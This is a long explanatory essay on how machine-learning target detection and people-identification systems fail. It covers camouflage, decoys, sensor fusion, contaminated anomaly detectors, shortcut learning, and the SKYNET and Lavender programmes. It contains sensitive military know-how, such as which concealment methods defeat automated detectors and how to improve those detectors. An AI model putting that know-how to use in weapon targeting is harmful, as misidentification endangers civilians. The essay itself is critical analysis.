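### Why bad imitations can do harm

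For multi-spectral camouflage, training on Qwen's pictures lowered the detector's score from 75.4 to 70.9, and training on Flux's lowered it to 66.5. Real multi-spectral camouflage changes a vehicle's surface but largely preserves its outline, so the original detector could still use the shape. The editing models had probably been trained on very few pictures of this material, and neither could imitate it reliably from a written description.

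Stein and colleagues blame this lack of knowledge for the poor results. The fake coverings probably hid or distorted parts that real ones leave visible, so the detector learned to rely less on cues that would have worked. It may also have learned to recognise marks left by the editing. Flux, for example, tended to draw camouflage more sharply than the rest of the photograph, although blurring its pictures to correct this brought no consistent improvement. A detector trained only on Flux's pictures scored 28.4 on uncamouflaged vehicles, down from 86.6.

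To improve the imitations, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen, training it a little further on a small set of examples. They had only 14 pairs of pictures for multi-spectral camouflage, each with a real photograph of a camouflaged vehicle and a version from which Qwen had removed the camouflage. The score then rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when edited pictures made up half the training data. That larger share lowered the scores for foliage and netting, so a developer would need to know which kind of camouflage to expect.

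Chance could account for some of these differences. The multi-spectral score with Qwen's ordinary pictures had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across training runs, about the size of the drop from 75.4. The black bars lowered the score by a similar amount with a quarter of the training data but raised it to 77.3 with half, which is hard to explain except as noise. The large gain on foliage is much less likely to be due to chance.

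The test also had only 303 pictures, with about 13 foliage pictures per vehicle type, so a single missed vehicle could change the overall foliage score by about a point. The standard deviations reflect differences between training runs, but not chance differences in which photographs were on the web. The researchers focused on the one-quarter share because it did best in the tests, which slightly inflates the result. The 69 multi-spectral pictures cover only four vehicle types, so their score isn't strictly comparable with the 86.6 for seven types.

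The test has two further gaps that matter more for targeting. It used ordinary photographs, so the fairly high score for multi-spectral camouflage doesn't show how well a detector would work with thermal images of it. All 15 types were also military, although the artificial camouflage included hay and tarpaulins, which cover many farm trailers too. A detector trained on tanks under hay, but never on trailers under hay, could learn to treat hay as a sign of a tank, and this test would not reveal the error.

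### Concealment in the field

Military Times cites Maven's figures to support the estimate by Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets. But the Maven figures concern bad weather and poor visibility, while Matviyuk was describing vehicles that soldiers had hidden. At his company and the other Ukrainian drone makers that Military Times interviewed, a human operator makes the final decision to strike.

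In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings. Some observers thought the tyres were protection against drones. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation in 2024, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above with tyres on its wings. A person can still make out a bomber in the pictures, so the tyres must leave most of the information visible. This suggests that they confuse models mainly by making the plane look unfamiliar, and that training on pictures of planes with tyres would help. There are no published figures on how often the tyres have misled a weapon.

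Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a robot without its software detecting them. Engineers had spent days training the software on Marines walking about. All eight reached the robot undetected, including two who somersaulted towards it, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed as a fir tree.

The story illustrates all three kinds of failure. The somersaulting Marines were in plain view but moved in a way that the training data had not included. The box removed nearly all the information about the people under it, and the branches added a false cue. The story is only an anecdote about eight people and one prototype. Developers could easily add somersaults to the training data afterwards, but they would still have to guess what the next eight people would try. People also have an advantage here that has little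 to do with eyesight, since anyone who notices a cardboard box crossing a road will suspect that someone is inside. An algorithm can also do better than people, as when only Maven's spotted the person in the bushes in Somalia.

### Decoys

Camouflage tends to cause false negatives, while decoys are meant to cause false positives. Suppose an area contains 30 real rocket launchers and 70 decoys that look exactly like them to an ordinary camera. A system that flags everything shaped like a launcher has a recall of 100% and a precision of 30%. Training on more photographs from such a camera would not raise the precision, because nothing in them distinguishes the launchers from the decoys.

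A second sensor might help distinguish launchers from decoys. Suppose a system has labeled 30 launchers and 70 decoys as launchers, and a thermal camera finds a matching heat pattern on 90% of the launchers and 20% of the decoys. Keeping only the objects that match leaves 27 launchers and 14 decoys, which raises precision from 30% to 66% but misses three launchers. The owner of the decoys can respond by heating them, which makes the thermal check much less useful.

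Striking a decoy mostly wastes the attacker's weapon, but mislabelled decoys in training data can endanger civilians. If annotators label decoys as launchers by mistake, the network may learn to classify a rough tube on a trailer as a launcher, and a good deal of farm and building machinery fits that description. Labelling the decoys correctly avoids this, provided that someone knows which objects were decoys.

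### Combining several sensors

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, tested three sensors together on a drone. Their multispectral camera splits red and near-infrared light into 25 narrow bands, which can reveal that a green net reflects light differently from leaves. The polarisation camera measures the direction in which light waves vibrate. Smooth man-made surfaces often affect this direction differently from soil and plants, so their edges can stand out. The third sensor is a thermal camera. The researchers combined the three on the reasoning that camouflage that works against one is unlikely to work against all of them.

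The researchers collected 3,726 sets of simultaneous pictures of five kinds of scale model (a jeep, and metal and plastic versions of both a tank and a missile vehicle). They used four fifths of the sets for training and the rest for testing. The scale models were only about 26 to 39 pixels across in the polarisation camera's pictures.

Each of the three cameras has its own detector. The system converts the detectors' bounding boxes into the polarisation camera's coordinates and checks which of them overlap. If at least two detectors find the same kind of vehicle in the same place, the system accepts the detection and averages their boxes, giving more weight to the more confident detector. It accepts a detection from a single camera only if the confidence is above 75%.

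Matching the boxes is hard because the cameras sit side by side and their images don't line up exactly. If a vehicle is 26 pixels across, an alignment error of 26 pixels leaves its boxes with no overlap. The system therefore enlarges small boxes before comparing them. Without this step, mAP fell from 82.7 to 26.0.

The table converts the published precision and recall into approximate numbers for 1,000 vehicles. A detection counts as correct here if it overlaps the true box by at least half, so the mAP scores are not comparable with those from TNO's stricter test.

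| Sensors | mAP | Vehicles found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared | 73.1 | 522 | 76 |
| Multispectral | 75.7 | 586 | 49 |
| Polarisation | 77.2 | 616 | 56 |
| All three stacked in one network | 78.3 | 636 | 55 |
| All three with voting | 82.7 | 704 | 79 |

Voting found 88 more vehicles than the best single camera and raised about 23 more false alarms. Wang and colleagues describe the vote as a way to suppress false alarms, but its precision of 89.9% was slightly lower than that of polarisation or multispectral pictures alone. What improved was recall, and the combined system still missed three vehicles in ten. (A second comparison in the paper gives polarisation alone a score of 73.8, which would make the gain from voting 8.9 points instead of 5.5.)

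If the three detectors missed vehicles independently, 92% of the vehicles would be found by at least one detector and 61% by at least two. The system's 70% is between these figures because it also keeps confident detections from a single camera. The system would find more vehicles if it accepted every detection, but it would also accept every camera's false alarms, including those that the multispectral detector raised among trees and mixed vegetation.

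In one of the published examples, the thermal camera missed a metal model of a tank. Wang and colleagues explain that bare metal typically emits only 5–30% of the theoretical maximum heat radiation for its temperature. At 20%, a plate 20 degrees warmer than its surroundings looks only about 4 degrees warmer to the camera, because most of the radiation it records from the plate is reflected. Most ordinary paints emit heat radiation well, so a painted steel tank with a running engine might be much easier to detect than the model.

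The metal and plastic versions also make this a partial test of whether detectors can tell real vehicles from decoys. But the detectors had labelled examples of both materials, which an army facing a new decoy would lack. The published scores are also averages over all five models, so they don't show how often the system mistook plastic for metal.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that scale models differ from real vehicles, and that fog, cloud and motion blur might reduce performance on faster aircraft. Fog could affect all three cameras at once, so their errors would no longer be independent and a vote among them would add little. The multispectral and polarisation cameras also need reflected light. On a dark night only the thermal camera would record much, and the system would accept its detections only when confidence was above 75%.

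## How the same faults act in supervised and unsupervised learning

Most of the errors described so far came from classifiers trained on labelled pictures. But armies have far more footage than they can label. Lee, Valisetty and colleagues (2018), in *Current and Future Applications of Machine Learning for the US Army*, a report from the Army's research laboratory, note that most data, especially in Army research, are unlabelled. Unsupervised methods can't learn wrong labels, because they use none, but they have their own versions of the same faults.

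### Clusters and anomaly scores

Clustering sorts unlabelled examples into groups whose members resemble one another. In k-means, a common method, the user chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the program picks *k* provisional centres. It assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This lowers the total

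Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|²

where *x*ᵢ is an example and *c*ᵢ is the centre of its group. The groups come out numbered, without names.

An anomaly detector learns what is normal and scores each new reading by how far it departs from that. The simplest score is the distance from the mean, μ, divided by the standard deviation, σ:

*z* = |*x* − μ| / σ

Suppose a thermal camera's readings of empty ground average 20, with a standard deviation of 2. A vehicle that reads 30 is 5 standard deviations above the average. A detector with a threshold of 4 standard deviations flags the vehicle, even though it was trained on data that contained no vehicles.

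Stein, Beaven and colleagues (2002), in an article on finding targets in airborne imagery, give the version for cameras that record many colour bands:

(*x* − μ)ᵀ Γ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Here *x* and μ are lists with one number per band, and the table Γ holds each band's spread and how the bands vary together. With a single band, the formula reduces to *z*². *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on estimating Γ, shows that researchers still use this detector, known as RX.

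The table gives the typical effect of each fault on each kind of method.

| Fault | Supervised classifier | Clustering | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing examples | Gives an unfamiliar object a name from its list | Puts it in the nearest group | Flags it, whether or not it is a target |
| Incorrect data | Learns the annotators' systematic mistakes | Wrong labels have no effect until people name the groups | Treats targets hidden in the "normal" data as normal |
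| Unrepresentative data | Relies on shortcuts, such as the ground | May group pictures by season or sensor instead of by object | Flags ordinary things in a new setting and may miss targets |
| Obscured input | Answers from whatever is still visible | May group smoky pictures together | Flags the smoke and may miss a target inside it |

### Missing examples

A classifier trained without examples of combine harvesters may label one a tank. An anomaly detector flags the harvester as unusual, which is more accurate. The best argument for using an anomaly detector is that it would also flag a rocket launcher that nobody had photographed before.

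Clustering can hide rare objects even when the data include them. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 cars, all about 4.5 metres long, 1,000 trucks whose lengths follow a bell curve around 8 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and 10 harvesters that are 10 metres long. With two groups, the harvesters join the trucks. Adding a third group doesn't separate them, because k-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between objects and their group averages. Giving the harvesters their own group would lower that total by about 40, since each of the ten is 2 metres from the truck average. Splitting the trucks into short and long ones lowers it by about 640, so the harvesters end up with the long trucks. Hodge and colleagues describe a rule that treats any group with only a few members as out of the ordinary, but it would not flag the harvesters here because they never get their own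 group.

Anomaly detectors can also have too few examples of the background. With 100 colour bands, Γ contains 5,050 separate numbers, and a small patch of ground may have too few pixels to estimate them. *SCOPE* tested RX on small pictures with barely more pixels than bands, and found that better estimates of Γ improved detection.

### Targets hidden in the "normal" data

K-means doesn't use labels, so wrong labels can't affect it. An anomaly detector has no written labels either, but its developers assume that everything in the training data is normal. Hodge and colleagues count this assumption as an implicit label that can be wrong.

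Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, write the training data as a mixture:

*P*(training) = (1 − ε) × *P*(normal) + ε × *P*(anomalous)

where ε is the share of anomalies. In the thermal example, suppose a share ε of the training readings came from vehicles, which average 30 with the same standard deviation of 2. The mean rises to 20 + 10ε and the variance to 4 + 100ε(1 − ε).

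| Vehicles in training data | Mean | Standard deviation | Score of a vehicle at 30 | Score of a smoke patch at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2% | 20.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 20.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 21.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

With 5% contamination, a threshold of 4 misses the vehicle. Lowering the threshold to 3.2 would catch it again, but the operator would first have to know about the contamination. The smoke patch also scores higher than the vehicle in every contaminated row, so any threshold low enough to catch the vehicle flags the smoke too.

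A hotter engine wouldn't make a vehicle much easier to detect if the vehicles in the training data were equally hot. As the contrast grows, the vehicle's score approaches √((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the contaminated fraction of the training data. This limit is 4.4 at 5% contamination and 3 at 10%. Above about 6%, no such vehicle can reach a threshold of 4.

The same oversight affects a supervised classifier less than the anomaly detector, because the classifier also trains on correctly labelled vehicles, which can outweigh the hidden ones. Suppose annotators missed vehicles in 50 of the 1,000 patches that they labelled "empty ground", but correctly labelled 1,000 other patches as vehicles. Of the 1,050 patches with readings of about 30, 1,000 are correctly labelled, so the classifier learns to give "vehicle" a probability of about 95% at that reading.

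*IMPACT* (2026), a paper on finding anomalies in measurements over time, tested this kind of contamination by moving some known anomalies into the training data, at rates from 2% to 10%. Detectors that treated all unlabelled data as normal got steadily worse as the rate rose, because they learned to accept anomalies like those in their training data. The paper's method looks for the hidden anomalies and relabels those it finds. On some datasets it did better with more contamination, since each anomaly it found became a useful example.

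Nobody has published the share of anomalies in military footage. Patra and Ben Taieb cite a survey of 57 test collections in which the median share was 5%, but this includes only anomalies that someone had already identified.

One remedy is to clean the training data first. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each example and then rebuilds it, for only ten rounds. After each round they measure how closely every example resembles its rebuilt version. This similarity tends to change more erratically from round to round for anomalies, so they delete the examples whose changes look unusual. In tests on data such as network traffic, card payments and heart recordings, cleaning kept at least 90% of the normal examples and raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall,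 by 11.2% on average across eight detectors.

The method stops working when contamination is heavy, because the anomalies are then no longer rare. It also deletes examples from clean data. Masakuna and colleagues accept this because they assume that oddities in training data are harmful noise. That assumption is risky for surveillance, since the rare scenes the method deletes could be funerals or harvests, and a detector trained without them is more likely to flag the next funeral or harvest.

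### When the picture supplies its own background

RX often uses the picture it is searching as its training data, estimating the mean and spread from the whole picture or from the pixels around each point. A target in the picture can then distort the background estimate it is compared with. *A Dataset for Evaluating Blood Detection in Hyperspectral Images* (2020) reports that a detector did better in pictures where the blood covered a small area, and suggests that larger stains distorted its estimate of the background.

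A parked column of tanks could have the same effect. Radar recognition begins with a step Zhou and colleagues call prescreening, which discards areas that obviously hold no target. Many prescreening methods compare each point with a ring of neighbours. If a fifth of the ring around one vehicle falls on the vehicle parked beside it, the first vehicle's score drops from 5 to 1.8, using the numbers from the thermal example. The two vehicles mask each other, although either would stand out alone.

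This approach adapts to new conditions. Suppose snow lowers the ground's average reading from 20 to 12 and a vehicle now reads 22. A detector that still uses the old mean and spread gives the average patch of empty snow a score of 4, so it flags about half of the snow. It gives the vehicle a score of only 1. If the detector estimates the background from the new picture instead, the vehicle scores 5 again.

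How much of the picture counts as background also affects what a detector flags. Stein, Beaven and colleagues explain that a detector using only nearby pixels can flag a lone tree on a grass plain, even if there is a wood elsewhere in the picture. One that uses the whole picture doesn't flag the tree, because it includes the wood in its background, but it also misses a target in the open that resembles any material found elsewhere.

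A single average may not describe even the nearby background. Suppose a vehicle with a reading of 20 stands where half the ground is grass at 10 and half is road at 30. The mean is 20, so the vehicle scores zero, although nothing else in the picture has a similar reading. Stein, Beaven and colleagues found that, in one airborne scene, the surroundings of more than 90% of the pixels did not fit the bell curve the formula assumes. They therefore also describe detectors that model several materials separately.

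### Clusters of the wrong thing

A supervised network learns the ground as a shortcut only if the ground helps to predict the labels. Clustering can go wrong even when the ground doesn't help to predict them. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of four kinds of picture, and a program describes each picture by the vehicle's length in metres and the brightness of the ground.

| | Length | Ground brightness |
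|---|---|---|
| Tank on snow | 7 | 200 |
| Truck on snow | 8 | 200 |
| Tank on grass | 7 | 80 |
| Truck on grass | 8 | 80 |

Snow is equally common behind tanks and trucks, so it doesn't help a classifier trained with labels tell them apart. K-means with two groups separates snow from grass because that split gives the smaller squared distances. It leaves each picture half a metre from its group's average length, a squared distance of 0.25. Separating tanks from trucks would leave each picture 60 brightness levels from its group's average, a squared distance of 3,600.

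Someone could rescale the two measurements or leave out the brightness, but they would need to know which differences matter. Labels supply that information to a classifier.

### What smoke does

Thick smoke that reads 10 on the thermal camera scores 5 on the clean model, the same as the vehicle, because the formula measures only distance from the mean. A developer could set the detector to ignore readings below the mean, but it would then miss a vehicle under a cooling cover.

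Thin smoke can completely hide a vehicle from a detector that scores how far each reading is from the average for empty ground. Suppose that average is 20, and smoke at 10 blocks half of the heat behind it and adds half of its own. A vehicle at 30 then reads 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20, and scores zero. Empty ground behind the same smoke reads 15 and scores 2.5, so the vehicle seems less unusual than the ground around it. A classifier that uses the vehicle's outline might still recognise it from its contrast with the ground.

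Clustering puts a smoky picture in whichever group is nearest. If the data contain many smoky pictures, they may form their own group that includes both tanks and school buses.

### Unusual does not mean hostile

Lee and colleagues say the Army could use anomaly detection to find "pattern of life" anomalies, meaning people who act differently from the norm, "suggesting that they may be performing some adversarial action". Drawing that conclusion from an anomaly score requires separate evidence that fighters act unusually and that few other people do.

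Suppose people make 10,000 journeys through a district in a day, 20 of them by fighters. Half of the fighters' journeys look unusual, and so do 1% of everyone else's. An anomaly detector flags 10 journeys by fighters and about 100 by civilians, so its precision is about 9%. The flagged civilians might be driving to a funeral or rushing a woman in labour to hospital at night. The detector misses the fighters' other 10 journeys because they look ordinary.

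War makes this worse because it disrupts ordinary life. A detector trained on a town's peacetime traffic would flag a lot of the traffic as abnormal on the day the residents fled.

Lee and colleagues also propose detecting objects missing from a database of known military equipment. This method could flag a harvester as well as an improvised rocket launcher, because neither would be in the database.

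### How names bring labels back

A commander can do little with a numbered cluster until someone names it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a person looks at a group of similar animal pictures and labels it "cat". Colijn and Podar argue that autonomous weapons require potential targets to be categorised, whichever kind of learning the weapons use.

When an analyst names a whole group, one mistake can mislabel many pictures. Suppose a cluster contains 360 pictures of military trucks and 40 of civilian trucks, and the analyst opens 20 at random. There is about a 12% chance that all 20 show military trucks. More often, the analyst sees one or two civilian trucks and names the group after the majority. In both cases, all 40 civilian trucks are labeled "military truck". An annotator who labeled the pictures one by one would have had a chance to get each one right.

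If developers then train a classifier on the named groups, these errors become ordinary wrong labels, and they are probably systematic. The 40 trucks are in the group because they share a feature with the military trucks, perhaps a canvas cover, so the classifier can learn to identify trucks with canvas covers as military.

### Measuring mistakes without labels

Precision and recall compare a system's answers with the right ones, so they require labels. Clustering programs can measure how compact their groups are without labels, but compact groups can still be wrong. In the snow example, the useless grouping is far more compact than the useful one.

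People can estimate an anomaly detector's precision fairly quickly, because they need to check only the flagged scenes. At 72 seconds each, as in the earlier examples, 100 flagged scenes take two hours. Estimating recall takes much longer. If one scene in 1,000 contains a target, finding 50 targets in a random sample means checking about 50,000 scenes, which takes 1,000 hours. An army that checks only the flagged scenes will know how many flags were false but not how many targets it missed.

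The lack of labels also makes it hard to adjust a detector. Patra and Ben Taieb correct a contaminated detector by adding a second opinion to its score:

new score = detector's normality score + *T*(*x*) / β

where *T*(*x*) is another program's estimate of how normal the input is, and β sets how little weight it gets. They note that choosing β from test results would take a sizeable labelled set, which users often lack. Their automatic version instead gives more weight to whichever program is more confident. That works only if confidence goes with accuracy, which it did not in the Air Force missile test.

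### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Standard tests can also miss a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found it in every anomaly detector it studied, at least in some cases. Each detector relied on different false clues, so combining several detectors reduced the problem.

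In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) extended the search to the large networks on which developers build other models. They use "unsupervised" broadly, to include self-supervised learning. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose scientists took part, reports that *Nature Machine Intelligence* has published the study.

The anomaly detection experiment used photographs of factory products. A simple detector compared each picture, pixel by pixel, with the most similar pictures of undamaged products, and only the five product types on which it worked well were kept. An analysis of the detector's anomaly scores showed that the defects raised them most, but that fine grain all over the picture also raised them.

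They then changed only the method that shrinks the photographs before the detector receives them. The new method smooths the pictures, which removes much of the grain. Although the pictures had improved, the detector's average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. For instance, if a defect adds 6 to the score the detector gives a product, the grain adds 5, and the threshold for flagging is 10, the product scores 11 and is flagged. Without the grain, it scores 6 and passes.

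The score of PatchCore, a more advanced detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring every picture before it reached the detector raised the scores under the new conditions to 0.93 for the simple detector and 0.96 for PatchCore. A targeting system could fail in a similar way if a software update changed how a drone compresses its video.

Kauffmann and colleagues also tested three networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation. CLIP learned by matching pictures with their captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned by matching two altered crops of the same picture. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each network's representations to tell apart eight types of truck, and another to tell apart 16 types of fish. They then made one clue useless in each task. For the trucks, they added a logo to every picture. For the fish, they kept only pictures with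 people in them and rebalanced the types.

| Accuracy | Trucks | Trucks, all with a logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

CLIP relied on lettering, such as the logo in the corner of two pictures of garbage trucks. Text helps to match a picture with its caption, so CLIP's training rewarded relying on it. SimCLR and Barlow Twins ignored the logo but responded to people more than to fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to training the models to match two crops of the same picture, since a person in the middle tends to appear in both crops and is enough to match them.

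They conclude that these shortcuts come more from the task the network was trained on than from the data. If so, adding more pictures of the same kind would not remove the shortcuts.

### Faults inherited from a base model

Developers often train one large network, known as a base or foundation model, on unlabelled data and then build many small classifiers on its representations. These classifiers need few labelled pictures, which is useful when the target is a rare vehicle.

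The classifier receives only the base model's representation of a picture, so when two objects have the same representation, every classifier built on that model must give them the same label. Correct labels can't separate the objects unless developers also retrain the base model. Usually the base model loses only some of the information that distinguishes two objects. SimCLR must have kept some information about the fish, since the classifier built on it still got 78.6% right.

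Kauffmann and colleagues show how such a fault can carry over to a new task. They built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. All the COVID-positive chest X-rays and some of the negative ones came from one mixed collection on GitHub, while most of the negative ones came from a US government collection.

The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It classified every government X-ray correctly. Its accuracy on the GitHub X-rays was 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID in 40% of the negative cases. The researchers traced the similarity between pairs of positive X-rays back to the pixels. In the pairs they show, it came from lettering printed on both images.

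The base model may not be the only cause of the mistakes. The classifier could also have learned a shortcut from its own training data, because every positive case came from GitHub. A classifier trained from scratch might therefore have made similar mistakes. The 40% figure is also based on only 25 negative X-rays.

The CLIP experiment with trucks is clearer evidence that the fault can lie in the base model. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, and accuracy on the pictures with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original pictures did not fall. One such repair could help every classifier built on the model. Unit markings on vehicles or coordinates printed over drone video might affect a targeting system in the same way, although nobody has published a test of either.

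Gaps in a base model's training data can spread in the same way. Patra and Ben Taieb used CLIP as the second opinion for detectors trained on data with 10% contamination. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures, CLIP raised the AUROC of a detector called CFLOW from 65% to 97%. On Real-IAD, a set of pictures of industrial parts, it lowered the AUROC of another detector, Reverse Distillation, from 89% to 69%. They attribute the drop to CLIP's lack of knowledge of such specialised subjects. Thermal and radar pictures of military vehicles are probably closer to the pictures of industrial parts than to the everyday ones.

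Double-checking also works less well when both models are built on the same base model. In the earlier road example, a second check raised precision from 15% to 77% because it confirmed as targets only 5% of the 495 civilian vehicles that the first had wrongly flagged. If the two shared a base model and the second therefore confirmed half of those vehicles, precision would rise only to about 25%.

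### What learning without labels solves

Learning without labels removes one source of error, since annotators can't mislead a program that never uses their answers. Fu and colleagues' results with co-learning, a partly self-supervised method, suggest that adding it to supervised training may also make a system more resistant to wrong labels.

Training without labels doesn't remove the data problem as a whole. In Kauffmann and colleagues' tests, the supervised network lost 0.6 percentage points on trucks and 2.0 on fish when the false clues became useless. Barlow Twins lost nothing on trucks but 7.5 points on fish, and CLIP lost more than the supervised network on both. A comparison of four networks on two tasks can't show that labels generally make a network more robust, but it doesn't support the idea that leaving them out does.

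Hodge and colleagues conclude that supervised detectors of unfamiliar inputs tend to outperform the alternatives because they learn from labeled examples. The labels must be complete and accurate, which is hardest to achieve for the rare objects an army most wants to find. A detector trained only on normal scenes does not need those labels, but someone still has to check the scenes for overlooked vehicles.

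## Identifying people from a few known examples

A system that looks for people usually starts with very few labelled examples. An intelligence service may know the phones of seven couriers and hold call records for a whole country. Researchers call training on such data positive-unlabelled learning. It lies between supervised and unsupervised learning, because only the confirmed cases have a label ("positive"). The service has no confirmed negatives, since anyone without a label could be a civilian or a courier it has yet to find.

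### The fair-sample assumption

One simple method trains a classifier to separate labelled records from unlabelled ones and then corrects its answers. For a person with record *x*, let *y* = 1 mean that the person really belongs to the group, and *s* = 1 that the service has already labelled them. If none of the labels is wrong, then

P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = P(*s* = 1 | *y* = 1, *x*) × P(*y* = 1 | *x*).

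The classifier estimates the probability that a person with a given record is labeled as a known member, but the service wants the probability that the person is a member. The usual assumption is that the known members are a fair sample of all members. Every member then has the same chance, *c*, of being labeled, whatever their record, and dividing the classifier's estimate by *c* gives the probability of membership.

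Suppose 10,000 adults live in a district, 200 of them are fighters, and the service knows 20 of the fighters, so *c* is 10%. Half of the fighters change phones often, and so do 400 civilians, which makes 500 phone-changers. If the known fighters are a fair sample, 10 of them are in this group. The classifier therefore gives a phone-changer a 2% chance of having a label (10 out of 500). Dividing by *c* gives a 20% chance of being a fighter, which is correct because 100 of the 500 are fighters.

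Now suppose the service found all 20 known fighters by looking for people who change phones. The classifier's estimate for someone who changes phones doubles to 4%, and the corrected estimate doubles to 40%. The 400 civilians in that group now get twice the correct probability of being fighters, while the 100 fighters who keep one phone get a probability of zero.

A test on the known fighters would not reveal the mistake. A system that flagged everyone who changed phones would find all 20 of them, an apparent recall of 100%, but only half of the 200 actual fighters.

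Capture and surveillance rarely produce a fair sample. Soldiers capture people in the places they raid, and analysts tend to find the contacts of people they already watch. The service also has to estimate *c*, which depends on how many members it has not found.

### SKYNET and 55 million phones

SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), is the best-documented attempt to find people this way. In June 2012, NSA analysts described an experiment in slides that Edward Snowden later leaked and The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015). They wanted to find other people who used phones in similar ways to a handful of couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The records covered about 55 million phone identifiers ("selectors") that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Software described each phone by 80 features of its calls and travel.

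The analysts had seven known examples, each a phone number paired with a SIM card's identity. They held back one pair at a time, trained on the other six, and checked how highly the software scored the missing one. For comparison, they used 100,000 random phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. Their first detector measured how far each phone was from the average of the known couriers. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, did far better. The table applies the false alarm rates on the slides to all 55 million phones, at the threshold where the system misses half of the couriers.

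| Method | False alarm rate | Phones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average courier | 20% | 11,000,000 |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

These are phones, and a person can have several, so the number of people would be somewhat lower. The slides don't give the number of real couriers. If couriers used 1,000 phones, the best version would flag 4,900 phones, 500 of them belonging to couriers, a precision of about 10%. With 100 courier phones, precision would be about 1%.

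The rates are based on little data. A rate of 0.008% means 8 phones out of 100,000, and with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.016%, or 1,900 to 8,700 phones in the full set. The threshold is even less certain, because missing half of seven couriers means missing three or four, so the threshold depends largely on the score of one phone in the middle. It is also unclear whether the analysts tested on different random phones from those they trained on. If they used the same ones, the false alarm rates are too low.

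The extra examples show how easily the fair-sample assumption fails. Analysts collected mobile numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Some of those numbers may have belonged to a courier's relatives or contacts. The filter also selected for travel, one of the things the software scored, so a courier who stayed at home had little chance of becoming an example.

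The analysts' evidence of success was that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under NSA surveillance, when a random 500 would contain fewer than one. The ranking clearly wasn't random, but being under surveillance doesn't make someone a courier. The Intercept (2015) reported that the visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's spy agency and a person described only as a "Sikh Extremist". If the extra training phones stayed in the ranking, some of the 21 may have scored highly only because the software had trained on them.

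### The journalist in the slides

The highest-scoring phone among those that had been to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders, and the travel and contacts this required could look much like a courier's. In a 2010 letter found at his compound, bin Laden discussed Zaidan as a journalist planning a documentary, which supports Zaidan's account.

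SKYNET was not the only source of the accusation against Zaidan, though people often cite him as its mistake. He already had a number in the US government's database of suspected terrorists, so The Intercept concluded that officials had probably identified him as a member earlier. The analysts then presented his high score as an example of what the program could do. If the earlier entry was wrong, two mistakes appeared to confirm each other. The software may even have been right that his phone moved like a courier's, since call records don't show whether a man is traveling as a courier or a journalist.

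No public evidence shows that a SKYNET score led to a strike. The slides describe the findings as preliminary, and the NSA refused to explain how it used information about the people the program identified. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather than what was said. His statement confirms the practice but doesn't show that SKYNET was part of it. Zaidan later sued the US government, arguing that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to kill. A federal judge dismissed his claim in 2018 because he had only speculation to link SKYNET to such a list.

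### Who counted as a member in Lavender

Reports link Israel's Lavender system much more closely to strikes, though the Israeli military disputes this. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with its sister outlet Local Call, relies mainly on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

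One senior officer said the Israeli military had not routinely tracked junior members before the war. The known examples were therefore probably weighted towards senior or closely watched members. Yet most of the people Lavender marked were supposedly junior, and a part-time guard, for example, may use a phone quite differently from those members.

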